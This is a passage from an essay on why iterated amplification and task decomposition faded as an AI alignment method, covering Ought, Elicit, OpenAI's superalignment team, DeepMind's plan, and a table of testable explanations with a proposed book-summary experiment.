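The method had few advocates, and most of them moved on to other work. Ought turned from experiments with people to Elicit, its research assistant tool. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Ought said that Elicit was based on supervising reasoning processes and implemented factored cognition. When asked whether anyone else was still researching the idea, Stuhlmüller named people who were interested in working on it, including Sam Bowman at New York University.

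In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now an independent company, and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought expected to operate minimally for the next few years. Two of the three board members who made the decision were Christiano and Owain Evans, who had written the 2019 guide to machine-learning projects on iterated amplification. The board believed that Elicit could pursue the same mission with more money. Elicit had raised $9 million and said that over 200,000 researchers used it every month. Its users wanted help with scientific papers, and Elicit could provide that without finding out whether a model can learn human values from decompositions.

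Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, later founded the Alignment Research Center. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critical survey of the field, reports that he was by then working on "heuristic arguments", a mathematical approach to alignment. OpenAI then put its remaining work on scalable oversight into a new team. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reports that the company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured and gave it four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

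These departures left fewer people working on the method who understood it. They are less convincing as a root cause, because researchers often leave an idea when it stops looking promising. Christiano's account of his own reasons is mixed. He had thought since early 2018 that the method needed fundamental additions, but he also said that he returned to theory for reasons other than a belief that the algorithms weren't ready for applied work. The 2018 paper was also public, so any developer could have hired someone to continue from it.

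### The idea under other names

Christiano said in 2023 that many people were still actively working on decomposition and that it was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the large AI companies. He thought it made sense to emphasize it less outside those companies, because the research benefits from scale. He also expected people who don't work on safety to be interested, since everyone wants a way to turn more computation into better answers.

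Much of what followed fits this description. Rubrics split up judgments, critics direct people to the part that needs checking, and coordinating agents hand out subtasks. Saunders directly connects the earlier work to the later, having moved from Ought to work on critics at OpenAI. DeepMind's plan still lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, though it gives them one short paragraph after a much longer discussion of critics and debate. According to the plan, iterated amplification is hard because a person must at first combine the subanswers, and recursive reward modelling is hard because someone must decide which simpler problems the helpers should train on.

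This explanation can be applied too broadly. If every division of labor counts as decomposition, companies were using it long before AI. The 2018 proposal was more specific, because the person's decompositions were also supposed to give the model its goals. Rubrics preserve some of this human role in setting goals when people write them, but most of it is lost when models write them. In the Fermat project, the goal was a theorem that people had stated in advance.

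### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many tasks don't decompose | Models trained on expert-made decompositions still do badly | They do well on most tasks |
| Training on whole tasks is stronger | It wins with equal computation and human time | Decomposition wins, or ties and catches more errors |
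| Pretrained models need only simple feedback | Simple feedback also yields honest answers on tasks that raters can't judge | Hidden errors grow while ratings improve |
| Most trained tasks can be checked | Developers turn to decomposition as checks run out | They rely on whole-answer judgments even then |
| Obfuscated arguments discouraged people | Internal plans from 2020 and 2021 cite the problem | Projects ended for other reasons |
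| People and organizations moved on | A new team gets good results with the old method | A well-funded team tries again and fails |
| Other methods absorbed the idea | Developers' training records show people setting goals through decompositions | The records show only models dividing up work |

Only developers can supply the internal plans and training records. Outside researchers could compare the training methods, perhaps starting with book summaries, since current models can read a whole book and GPT-3 couldn't. They could train one copy of a model on people's ratings of whole-book summaries and another on ratings of summaries of shorter sections, using the same number of hours of human work for each. A third copy could train on ratings from people who had a critic's help but hadn't read the book. People who knew the books and hadn't done any of the rating would then count the errors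 and omissions in each copy's summaries, including those the raters had missed.
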